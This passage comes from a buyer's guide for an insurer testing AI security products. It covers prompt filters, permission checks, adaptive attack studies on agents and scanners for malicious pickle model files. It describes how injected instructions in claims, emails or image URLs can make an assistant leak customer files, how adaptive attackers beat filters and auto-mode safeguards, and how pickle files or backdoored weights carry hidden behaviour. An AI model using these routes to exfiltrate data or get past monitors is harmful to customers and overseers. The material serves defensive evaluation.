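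| Canary tokens | Action on objective | Remediation | External | Low | Low | Low |

The filter is easy to install but needs constant updates because attackers keep finding new wordings. A buyer who compares only purchase prices will miss the cost of these updates.

Least-privilege tool access gives an agent only the tools it needs for the current step. Brodt and colleagues list it under lateral movement, which seems too narrow for the insurer. If the assistant has no email tool while it reads an incoming claim, an instruction in that claim can't make it email a file then, so the control can also act at the final stage. It doesn't limit whom the assistant may email once it has the tool. A rule about recipients belongs to another of their classes, programmable policies, which they rate as prevention or mitigation depending on how strict the policy is.

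A sandbox runs the agent's actions in an isolated environment with strict limits on what can go in or out. This works well for an agent that runs code, but it is less useful to the insurer because the harmful action is sending an email, which the assistant has to do as part of its job.

Canary tokens are unique markers that a defender hides in sensitive data. If one turns up in outgoing traffic, somebody has taken the data. The insurer could put a single fake customer in its database, but the stranger wants one real customer's file and may never access the fake one, so every record would need its own marker. Even then, the assistant might summarise or re-encode the file and drop the marker. Brodt and colleagues note that models often disguise stolen data this way during attacks on companies.

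Only three of the 21 classes count as prevention, even in part, and the paper generally concludes that strong prevention makes a system less useful. But it rates the loss of usability from programmable policies as anywhere from low to high. A rule that lets the assistant email a claim file only to addresses already on that claim would probably reduce its usefulness to the insurer very little.

Some stages of an attack have hardly any defences. Brodt and colleagues found none for reconnaissance, three for command and control, three for lateral movement and seven for the final action. The shortage for lateral movement is more worrying than the lack for reconnaissance, because 11 of their 36 attacks included lateral movement and only one included reconnaissance. In the insurer's case, a worm could travel from the assistant to its customers' own email assistants, and none of the three products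 under review addresses that.

### Acting early or late

A control at the start of the chain can stop an attack before it reaches any data, but it has to judge text whose purpose may be unclear. For example, an insurer might receive a message that says, "Please send my full claim file to my solicitor at the address below." Either a genuine claimant or a thief might write that. Kim and colleagues blame much of the false-alarm problem in input guardrails on this kind of ambiguity, more than on inaccurate detectors.

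A control on the email tool has more information to use. It can compare the recipient with the addresses on the claim, and the attachment with the customer who asked for it. Kim and colleagues point out that such checks catch attacks that look harmless as text and become harmful only when the agent acts. They also take more time and computing power, because they must wait for the model's output and often process more data.

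By then the assistant has already read the customer's file. That does little harm if the data stays inside the company, but the data may be able to leave without the email tool. If staff view the assistant's replies in a program that loads images automatically, an attacker can have the assistant put customer details in an image's web address, and the program will send them to the attacker's server. The insurer has to list every such route before it relies on a late check.

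*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* recommends separate defences for the two ends of the chain, one for hostile intent in the text and one for the details of a tool call. It also reports results for models trained to predict an attack's progress, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. In predicting whether an attack would get past the defences, the models had an F1 of 0.81 on a random split of the data but 0.41 on a later phase of submissions. Their F1 for predicting whether a tool call had the right destination barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.94.

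The late predictions were better, but not nearly as good as 0.94 makes them look. Most of the tool calls apparently had the right destination, so a model that always predicted success would also have scored well. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, isn't inflated in this way, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was only 0.63 for destinations in the later phase and 0.46 for getting past the defences.

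An alarm late in an attack should also start an investigation, because the earlier stages must already have succeeded. Hutchins and colleagues recommend that defenders reconstruct those stages after every detection. If the permission check stops an email to a stranger, the insurer should find the message that prompted the email, search for similar messages, and look for anything the assistant saved in the meantime.

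### Why a count of stages misleads

Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks injections into components, likewise treats the stages as optional steps that may occur out of order.

Lockheed Martin's claim that one defence breaks the chain holds only if the attack passes through the defended stage. A vendor whose product covers reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement can report coverage of four stages out of seven, or 57%. But 14 of the 36 attacks skipped all four, so the product would have had no chance to stop them. A product that acts only on the final action covers one stage, or 14%, but all 36 attacks reached that stage.

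Merged stages can also inflate a score. If one email contains both the injection and the jailbreak, a vendor whose filter blocks that email can claim credit for stopping two stages.

The insurer should write out its own attacks instead. The stranger's simplest route has three steps: his message enters the assistant's context, the assistant follows it, and the email goes out. A product that acts on none of these steps does nothing against this attack, however many other stages it covers. If the insurer blocks this route, the stranger may look for another.

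### What another layer adds

Companies often buy several products in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the products fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all of them equals their miss rates multiplied together.

Take some new invented rates for the insurer. The filter misses 10% of attacks, the model complies with 20% of those that reach it, and a permission check misses 10% of harmful emails. Out of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 pass the filter, the model complies with 200, and the check lets 20 emails go:

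0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Now suppose the check misses 60% of the harmful emails that come from attacks the filter missed. Of the 200 emails, 120 now get out:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The result is six times as bad, although the check could still miss just 10% of harmful emails overall. This happens when the same property helps an attack get past both controls. For example, the filter doesn't flag a polite request from a supposed solicitor. If the stranger has also persuaded the assistant to add his address to the claim, the permission check will approve the email too.

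The general rule uses conditional rates. If *F* means that the filter misses the attack, *M* that the model complies and *C* that the check misses the email, then:

Pr[all three fail] = Pr[*F*] × Pr[*M* given *F*] × Pr[*C* given *F* and *M*]

The model's rate must be conditional too, measured only on attacks that get past the filter. In the insurer's earlier trial, the assistant obeyed 6% of the attacks without the filter, but 40% of those that got past it. Multiplying the 10% of attacks that got past the filter by 6% would have predicted 0.6 successes per 100 attacks, but there were four.

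For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same thing with a correlation, ρ, between the two sets of failures:

Pr[both fail] = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate miss rates. If both are 10% and the failures are independent, 1% of attacks pass both layers. If the failures have a correlation of about 0.56, 6% pass both. The second layer still cuts successful attacks from 10% to 6%, but the insurer would be paying for a reduction to 1%.

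### How often layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different controls miss the same bad actions. The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which a control should block. The controls were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models that judged each action. The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would have meant that 1.1% got past both, but the actual figure was 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed.

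Using judges from different vendors made little difference. If the insurer's filter is a language model and the insurer adds another to check outgoing emails, it shouldn't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both will miss. A fixed rule about recipients is more likely than a second language model to fail on different cases from the filter.

Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges failed together, but the formal tests weren't strong enough to establish independence. The rules had an advantage, since their developers had tuned them on one of the three sets of examples and patched them after seeing another. On the third set, which covers cloud systems and similar topics, the rules missed 53% of bad actions, so they may be a poor control even if they fail independently of the judges. No attacker in the study adapted to the controls, and someone who knows the rules can write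 an action that matches none of them.

A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee a safer system either. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. The extra rules caught nothing that a team of three judges had let through. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate, but a customer who already had three judges would gain no protection from the added rules.

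How referrals are counted can also change the result. One judge referred 47 of the 560 bad actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The insurer can count a referral as a catch only if an employee will review the email before it goes out.

### Measuring the conditional rate

The insurer can measure how the layers fail together by sending one set of attacks through the whole system, using dummy customer records and an outside mailbox it controls. It should switch off blocking but record what each control would have done. The testers then select the attacks that the filter would have passed and in which the assistant tried to email the file. The conditional miss rate is the share of those emails that the permission check would have allowed.

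They also need a rate to compare it with. The check works on emails, and most attacks that the filter stops would never have produced one. Yang avoids this problem by treating the agent as already compromised and giving the proposed actions directly to each control. The insurer could likewise give the check harmful emails based on all its attacks, including those the filter catches. If the check misses 10% of these emails but 60% of the emails from attacks that pass the filter, the two controls tend to fail together.

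The test needs many attacks. At the rates above, 1,000 attacks would produce only 20 emails for the conditional measurement. If the check missed 12 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. With 10,000 attacks and 200 emails, the interval would narrow to roughly 53% to 67% at the same miss rate. New wordings of the same attack add less precision than these figures imply, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

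Testers also have to send the same messages to both controls. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against attacking each control separately and then checking whether the same goals succeeded. A thief may get a customer's file past either control with a different message for each, but have no single message that gets past both. Results can also correlate because some goals are easier than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards, the results had a correlation of 0.62. None of their pairs of safeguards was measurably above that level, so a high correlation between two products doesn't prove that they share a weakness.

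Even a correct conditional rate applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who faces the whole system will look for messages that pass every control. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of safeguards as a unit and compared the results with estimates from attacks on each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimates overstated how well the stack resisted attack.

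The stack also raised more false alarms than the separate measurements suggested, refusing 83% of harmless test prompts rather than 60%. Any one layer can block a legitimate request, so if the insurer's permission check wrongly stops 1% of outgoing emails, those delays add to the roughly 4,000 genuine messages that the filter already holds up each month.

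## Testing prompt filters and agent safeguards against attackers who adapt

The insurer's trial of its prompt filter was only a static test. The insurer also needs an adaptive test to learn how well the filter stops an attacker who rewords his message after each failure, and it has to settle several details of the test before the attacks begin.

### Setting up the test

The insurer should record the exact versions of the filter, the model and the claims software, because a result applies only to the versions that produced it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, reports tests of the company's programming agent. It gives the version numbers of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, and notes that OpenAI had since updated one of the safeguards in the comparison.

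A filter's settings can affect its test results as much as its version does. Many filters give each message a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a vendor could make a filter look better by measuring detection at a strict setting and false alarms at a lax one. The insurer should measure both at the setting it intends to use.

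SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a commercial laboratory's plan for testing AI firewalls. It uses each vendor's recommended defaults with no custom tuning, because companies commonly deploy products that way. This makes the comparison between products fair. A company that plans to tune its filter should tune it first, then test it on messages it didn't use for tuning.

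Testers should attack the whole claims assistant, not just the filter, through every route open to a stranger, including the message box, email bodies, attached PDFs and photographs of damage. Before the real attacks, SecureIQLab runs a few obvious ones to confirm that the product intercepts what goes into the model, what the application retrieves for it and what comes out. Without this check, the insurer could mistake a badly connected filter for a weak one.

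The test also needs harmless messages that resemble attacks. Eight of the 32 scenarios in SecureIQLab's plan use such messages, including security training material that discusses prompt injection, order numbers that look like passwords, text in several languages, and long documents that a filter might mistake for an attempt to overload the system. The insurer can find its own examples in old claims. A customer may write "please ignore my previous email", and an assault victim's statement will describe violence. A false-positive rate measured only on routine requests for a claim form would leave out the messages that a filter is most likely to flag by mistake.

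### Running fixed attacks, then adaptive ones

A static test should come first because it requires few resources and is easy to repeat. It exposes installation errors and lets the insurer reject any filter that misses well-known attacks.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of these defences add protective wording to the model's instructions, some train the model to resist, some put a filter around the model, and some plant a hidden signal that an injection should disturb. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

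In most of the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the system's responses, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. The tests on agents used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading content that an attacker may have tampered with. The program had up to 800 tries at each scenario. The results below are for four filters protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

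| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard did best. With Gemini, it stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. With three other models, the adaptive attack succeeded between 49% and 64% of the time. The agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. The medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they make the attacks look slightly easier than they were.

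With a different model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed in every scenario, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A vendor who tested a filter only with the fixed attack could truthfully report that no attack succeeded, although none would have succeeded without the filter either.

Static and adaptive results can differ and both be correct. A static test estimates the average success rate over a list of attacks, while an adaptive test looks for the most successful attack that someone can find with a given amount of effort. If 99 attacks on a list never work and one always does, the static success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. Even when no single attack is reliable, someone with 800 tries has more chances to succeed than someone with one, which accounts for part of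 the gap in the table.

Reports of adaptive attacks should therefore state how many tries the attacker made, what the attacker knew, and what the attacker learned after each try. In the tests on filters, Nasr and colleagues gave the attack program the filter's verdict and confidence score. Knowing the defence helped the attack against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and compares the tool calls. With Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of how it worked.

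The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every one of them. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. An adaptive test should therefore include skilled people as well as software, at least for now.

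Most of the participants' submissions failed, however. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded with any model. A vendor could advertise that figure even though people had beaten MELON with every base model they tried in the comparison. The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor way to compare products. With PromptGuard switched on, that share rose for five of the six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people took part, or they reused what had worked before.

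Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. Their attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, because the content could not change the plan. They note that such defences suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. Their results are so strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist hostile text, but not against a fixed rule about whom the insurer's assistant may email.

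### Checking how the test counts successes

A program that grades attacks can count a failed attack as a success or a successful one as a failure. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attack program raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not show whether the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. In the competition, the automatic judge misgraded some submissions, and people had to decide the appeals.

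Missed successes are harder to notice, because nobody reviews an attack that the judge has marked as a failure. This is the main problem with *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). They placed three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's instructions. A second language model then tried to extract them, sending ten attacks in each round and using the replies to plan the next. Over more than 20,000 attacks, the study compared nine configurations, including one with no defence and one that combined every defence except the output filter.

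Short tests made most of the defences look stronger than they were. One defence, which repeated its security rules at both ends of the instructions, had only one minor leak in 250 attacks (0.4%) over 25 rounds, but it leaked the secrets in round 277. The configuration most like the insurer's prompt filter, an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, lasted only 39 rounds.

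Attackers defeated every defence except the output filter, which is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with the filter used alone or with the other defences. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000, so the 15,000 may cover only one of the two configurations.

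The larger problem is that the judge and the filter checked for almost the same thing. The judge counted a leak if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's assigned name, or seven or more consecutive words of its instructions. The filter had already blocked replies containing that text, so if the filter worked at all, the judge had almost no leaks left to count. A reply that paraphrased the instructions or encoded a secret could pass the filter and still be counted as a success for the defence.

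Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss reworded and encoded leaks. They also describe attacks on other defences that gained information from the pattern of the model's refusals. The model never stated the secret, so an output filter would have had no text to match. The zero result therefore covers word-for-word leaks of text that the filter's developers knew in advance, in reply to single messages sent directly to one model. It doesn't cover longer conversations or instructions hidden in documents. Deep and most of the other researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends that companies use tools like theirs.

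The filter is still worth having. The other defences let secrets out word for word, and the filter prevented this with a few lines of code. The insurer could use the same method to protect passwords or the assistant's own instructions. It works less well for customer records, because the assistant has to send customers their own details, and the filter can't tell from the text alone whether they are going to the right customer.

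The insurer should therefore judge whether an attack succeeded by a different method from the one its filter uses. If the filter matches text, testers should read what arrives in the outside mailbox and decide whether it reveals a customer's information in any form. They should also read a random sample of the attacks marked as failures.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

Even when the judging is sound, interpreting a result of zero successful attacks takes some arithmetic. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer, and its auto mode replaces most requests for human approval with an automatic check. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this safeguard in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario placed malicious instructions in content that the agent would read, and the testers ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against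 any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, the bound is 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios, because an agent that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore it again. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results. When the runs are only partly correlated, a common approximation for the effective number of independent results is 720 divided by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

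| How alike the ten runs are | Independent results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 720 | 0.4% |
| Fairly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same (ρ = 1) | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from the auto-mode results, because every run ended the same way. A cautious reader should use the 4.1%.

All these bounds also require the 72 scenarios to be a random sample of the attacks that matter, which they were not. The testers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported results, so nobody adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. By the grades used earlier for the insurer's filter, this was a careful test, but on fixed attacks.

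The test also could show little about what auto mode adds, because even with no safeguard in place, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be due to chance. The attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at 19.03% in its least restricted mode and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review on. Since the scenarios can produce successful attacks, the low rate for the Claude models seems to come mainly from the models themselves.

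On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three of five runs. Two versions of a second attack worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were small and didn't give a general success rate.

Though small, the samples are large enough to show that Rehberger had almost certainly found an attack far more effective than those in the commissioned test. Three successes in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. If the true rate for that attack had been 4%, three or more successes in five runs would happen about once in 1,700 repetitions of the experiment. The earlier result of zero could still be correct, because an average over 72 scenarios provides no upper bound on the success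 rate of an attack from outside the set.

Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode blocked the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running. A success rate would not show this, so the insurer should have its testers record what each safeguard did after an attack succeeded, as well as before.

Other tests of auto mode gave different miss rates because they used different material. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers blocked only 13.6% of the same commands when asked to approve them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported for production traffic, largely because the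 check didn't cover file edits. That test used 128 scenarios and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* A vendor asked for the miss rate of a product like this could give any of these figures.

### Counting repeated tries

As the earlier calculation for a 2% success rate showed, repeated tries make at least one success much more likely. The stranger has 500 tries, and with a 5% miss rate, 20 independent tries are enough for a 64% chance of at least one success.

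Suppose the insurer's assistant had passed a test like Trajectory's, with no successful attacks in 720 independent attempts. The upper bound of 0.4% for one attempt would still allow the stranger an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance was below 10%, the insurer would need about 14,200 independent attempts without a success. Few buyers can run a test that large, and the result would still cover only attacks like those it tried.

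Limiting the number of tries is cheaper. If the insurer suspends a sender after five blocked messages, a stranger needs many email addresses to make 500 attempts. The limit won't help much if he can practise elsewhere and send only his best message, but it removes the easiest way to exploit a small miss rate.

The calculation also depends on what a published percentage measures. Digital Applied (2026), summarising a document that Anthropic published with its Claude Fable 5 model, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on programming tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. If all the successes came from a few weak scenarios, the share of scenarios would be much lower. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an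 attack succeeded, no further calculation is needed. The insurer can settle this by asking the vendor for the number of successes in each scenario.

### Reading the results of commercial laboratories

Few buyers have the staff to run a large adaptive test, so many will look for one that a laboratory has already run. The closest published example covers web protection products, which inspect traffic to websites and to the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* summarises the laboratory's 2026 test of 12 such products, which used 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. Scores for blocking prompt injection ranged from 35% to 100%, and nine products scored 100%.

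SecureIQLab sent every product the same attacks, as a fair comparison requires, whereas Nasr and colleagues changed their attacks to suit each defence and beat the filters 71% to 94% of the time. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. The laboratory's scores give buyers good reason to avoid the three products that missed attacks the other nine stopped, but they don't show how long those nine would last against someone who revised his attacks.

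The announcement doesn't give the number of prompt injections among the 1,608 attacks, so a buyer can't calculate the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score. If there were 50, a product that stopped them all could still miss up to 5.8% of similar attacks. Only 35 of the harmless requests involved language models, and a product that blocked none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 8%. For the insurer, that would mean up to 16,000 wrongly blocked items a month. On the other 1,452 harmless requests, four products raised no false alarms and one raised 275.

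SecureIQLab kept the language-model results out of the products' main security scores, so a high overall score in this test is no evidence of how well a product blocks prompt injection. Web protection may also miss much of what the claims assistant reads, because many claims arrive by email.

The laboratory's 32-scenario plan for AI firewalls is closer to what the insurer needs. Eight scenarios test the model's input, 13 test its output, three test the documents that the application retrieves, and eight contain the harmless look-alikes. SecureIQLab combines prepared attacks with manual testing and runs each case several times. The human testers could make the testing partly adaptive, although the plan's description of the attacks doesn't include how many tries they get or what feedback they receive. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so it may not cover the permission check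 on the insurer's email tool.

Its scoring system needs care as well. A product earns 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking without logging, 25% for logging without blocking, and nothing if it does neither. Ignoring the extra weight given to more serious risks, a filter that blocks everything but keeps no logs would score 75%. So would one that logs everything but blocks only two attacks in three:

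(2/3 × 100%) + (1/3 × 25%) = 75%

The insurer might reasonably prefer either product, but the two would leave it with very different problems, so it should ask for the blocking rate and the logging rate separately.

SecureIQLab (2026) announced in March that it would test up to 20 vendors and publish the results before the Black Hat security conference in August. The test's entry on the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) website, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives a publication date of 20 July, but the results don't seem to have appeared. Until they do, vendors can claim only that they were considered for the test or took part in it.

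SecureIQLab belongs to AMTSO, an industry body whose standard covers how a laboratory conducts a test. AMTSO lists when and how SecureIQLab notified vendors and when testing was due to begin. SecureIQLab's plan follows an AMTSO template, with sections on funding, disputes and vendors who opt out. Vendors can examine their preliminary results and challenge them with evidence, and the laboratory will retest a product if it finds a configuration error. These rules make it harder for a laboratory to misrepresent a product through carelessness or bias. They don't ensure that the attacks are difficult, and SecureIQLab takes sole responsibility for the plan's content.

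Funding affects which tests take place and who sees the results. SecureIQLab says it paid for both tests itself and vendors had no influence on them. It can still earn money from vendors afterwards. When it announced a separate test of cloud firewalls, it invited vendors to buy reprints and license badges, which a vendor with a poor score is unlikely to want. Trajectory Labs worked for Anthropic, whose product did well. The result may still be accurate, especially as Anthropic didn't see the scenarios in advance, but a vendor can usually choose whether to publish a test it has paid for. The insurer should ask each vendor whether it commissioned other tests and what the results were.

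### Whether the attackers are too strong

A vendor whose filter does badly in an adaptive test may object that few criminals have the skill and computing power of a research team from three leading AI companies. The objection has some merit. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their search program had access to each filter's confidence score, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The stranger attacking the insurer would see neither. Many real attackers also use much simpler methods, as the earlier discussion of realistic attackers showed.

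But the median successful attack took only 21 to 46 tries against the four filters in the table, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, while the stranger has 500. He can also make up for some of the missing feedback by practising on his own copy of the insurer's open-weight model, and on the filter too if he can identify and obtain it. The participants in the competition did not know which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

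Attackers can also share what they find, so only one person needs the skill to discover an attack like Rehberger's. Others can copy it until someone fixes the weakness. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The insurer may well buy one for that purpose, as long as it doesn't rely on the filter to protect customer records from a determined attacker.

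The best way to settle the disagreement is to record how success grows with the number of attempts. The insurer could report the share of goals that testers achieved within one, 10, 50 and 500 attempts, once with the feedback a stranger would get and once with the filter's scores. Managers can then look at the result for 10 attempts if they think real attackers give up quickly, or for 500 if they expect persistence. If testers get customer files out within 10 attempts even without the scores, the results for stronger attackers hardly matter.

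### Testing again after an update

Vendors update filters often, and an update can make a product worse at stopping attacks it used to catch. Anthropic describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic strengthened the safeguard, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated safeguard caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

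If the safeguard had missed 12% of 1,000 attacks, those changes would mean that it caught 60 of the 120 it used to miss and let through about 18 of the 880 it used to stop. Total misses would fall from 120 to about 78. But if one of the 18 were the simplest way to steal a customer's file, the insurer would be worse off. It should therefore rerun its old attacks after every update and check which results changed, as well as the total.

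The insurer should also keep some attacks secret from the vendor, as Apollo did. A vendor that sees every attack can fix those cases and improve its score without making the filter much better at stopping new ones. The secret attacks will eventually become less useful too, because testers learn which kinds work and the insurer adjusts its settings in response. The insurer should then replace them with attacks from a new adaptive test.

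The fixed attacks can run automatically overnight. The adaptive test costs more, so the insurer might repeat it once a year and whenever it changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool or lets it read a new kind of document. Any of these changes could invalidate an earlier result even if the filter stayed the same. Anthropic has since announced that auto mode will become the default in most of its Claude apps, and notes that its published test data are specific to Claude Code.

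## Testing scanners for model files and software packages

Even a perfect prompt filter can't protect the insurer from a malicious model file. To test the scanner meant to catch such files, the insurer has to understand how opening a file of numbers can run a program.

### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. Many instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, but some import a function by name and call it, because restoring a complicated object may require running code. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of an object that calls a function to read its weights from disk. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it when someone loads the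 file.

Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but the format remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% had no other format.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, and loading them doesn't call any function named in the file. But weights are useless without the program that defines the model's architecture, and Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) point out in *SafePickle* that developers have to share that program separately. It may be a script in the same repository, next to a list of packages to install. Kellas and colleagues also found repositories that kept an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version, and adapted language models that came with an extra pickle file of training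 settings. A model described as being in safetensors may therefore have only one file in that format.

Other formats fall in between. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, allow operations that an attacker might abuse, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used them.

### What scanners look for

Some scanners use a denylist of forbidden functions. PickleScan and ModelScan, both open source, read a pickle's instructions without running them and raise an alarm if they find a listed function. Python offers many ways to do the same thing, so the lists are never complete. Harmless models also use some of the listed functions. For example, a widely used library's routine training-settings files call `getattr`, which looks up a property of an object.

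An allowlist permits only the functions named on it. PyTorch, the most popular framework for building models, has used one by default since November 2024, in its weights-only unpickler. This is a loader rather than a scanner, so it acts when someone opens the file. It can stop an attack nobody has seen before, but it also refuses harmless models that need an unlisted function. PickleBall tries to refuse fewer harmless models by analysing a library's source code and making a separate allowlist for each type of model. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

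Static analysis, which examines a file without running it, can do more than match names. Fickling translates pickle instructions into readable Python so an analyst can see what a function would do. SafePickle gives the proportion of each type of instruction to a trained classifier. Static analysis can find code that would not run during a test, but not code that the file would download later.

A trial load runs the model in isolation and records what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which records requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file or connect to a network. It traces each request to the loading step or model operation that caused it, then compares the sequence of requests with 195 attack patterns. This can catch malicious code however an attacker has disguised it, if the code runs. Code that waits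 for a particular date or checks whether it is on a test machine may do nothing during the trial.

"Signature" has two meanings here. In antivirus software, it is a pattern that identifies known malware. ClamAV, which relies on such patterns, caught under 4% of the malicious models that Ohayon and colleagues collected. A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file's exact bytes. Together with a provenance record of who built the model and from what, it can reveal that someone has replaced the file, for example by using a publisher's stolen hub password, but it can't show that the publisher is honest.

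None of these methods is designed to find a backdoor in a model's weights. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The insurer's model might handle every claim correctly until one contains a certain phrase, then send files to whatever address follows it. The model file needs no malicious code for this, because the behaviour comes from the weights, which look like ordinary numbers. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoors from the threats that PickleBall addresses.

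An attack can also use code to alter a model. Nelson's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* reports on a pickle exploit that does this. A scanner might catch the code in the original file. But if someone loads that file and saves the altered model as safetensors, the new file keeps the bad behaviour without the code that caused it.

### Results on known files

Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. ModelTracer, in the second row, is an earlier trial-loading scanner.

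| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused | Harmless models that pass or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
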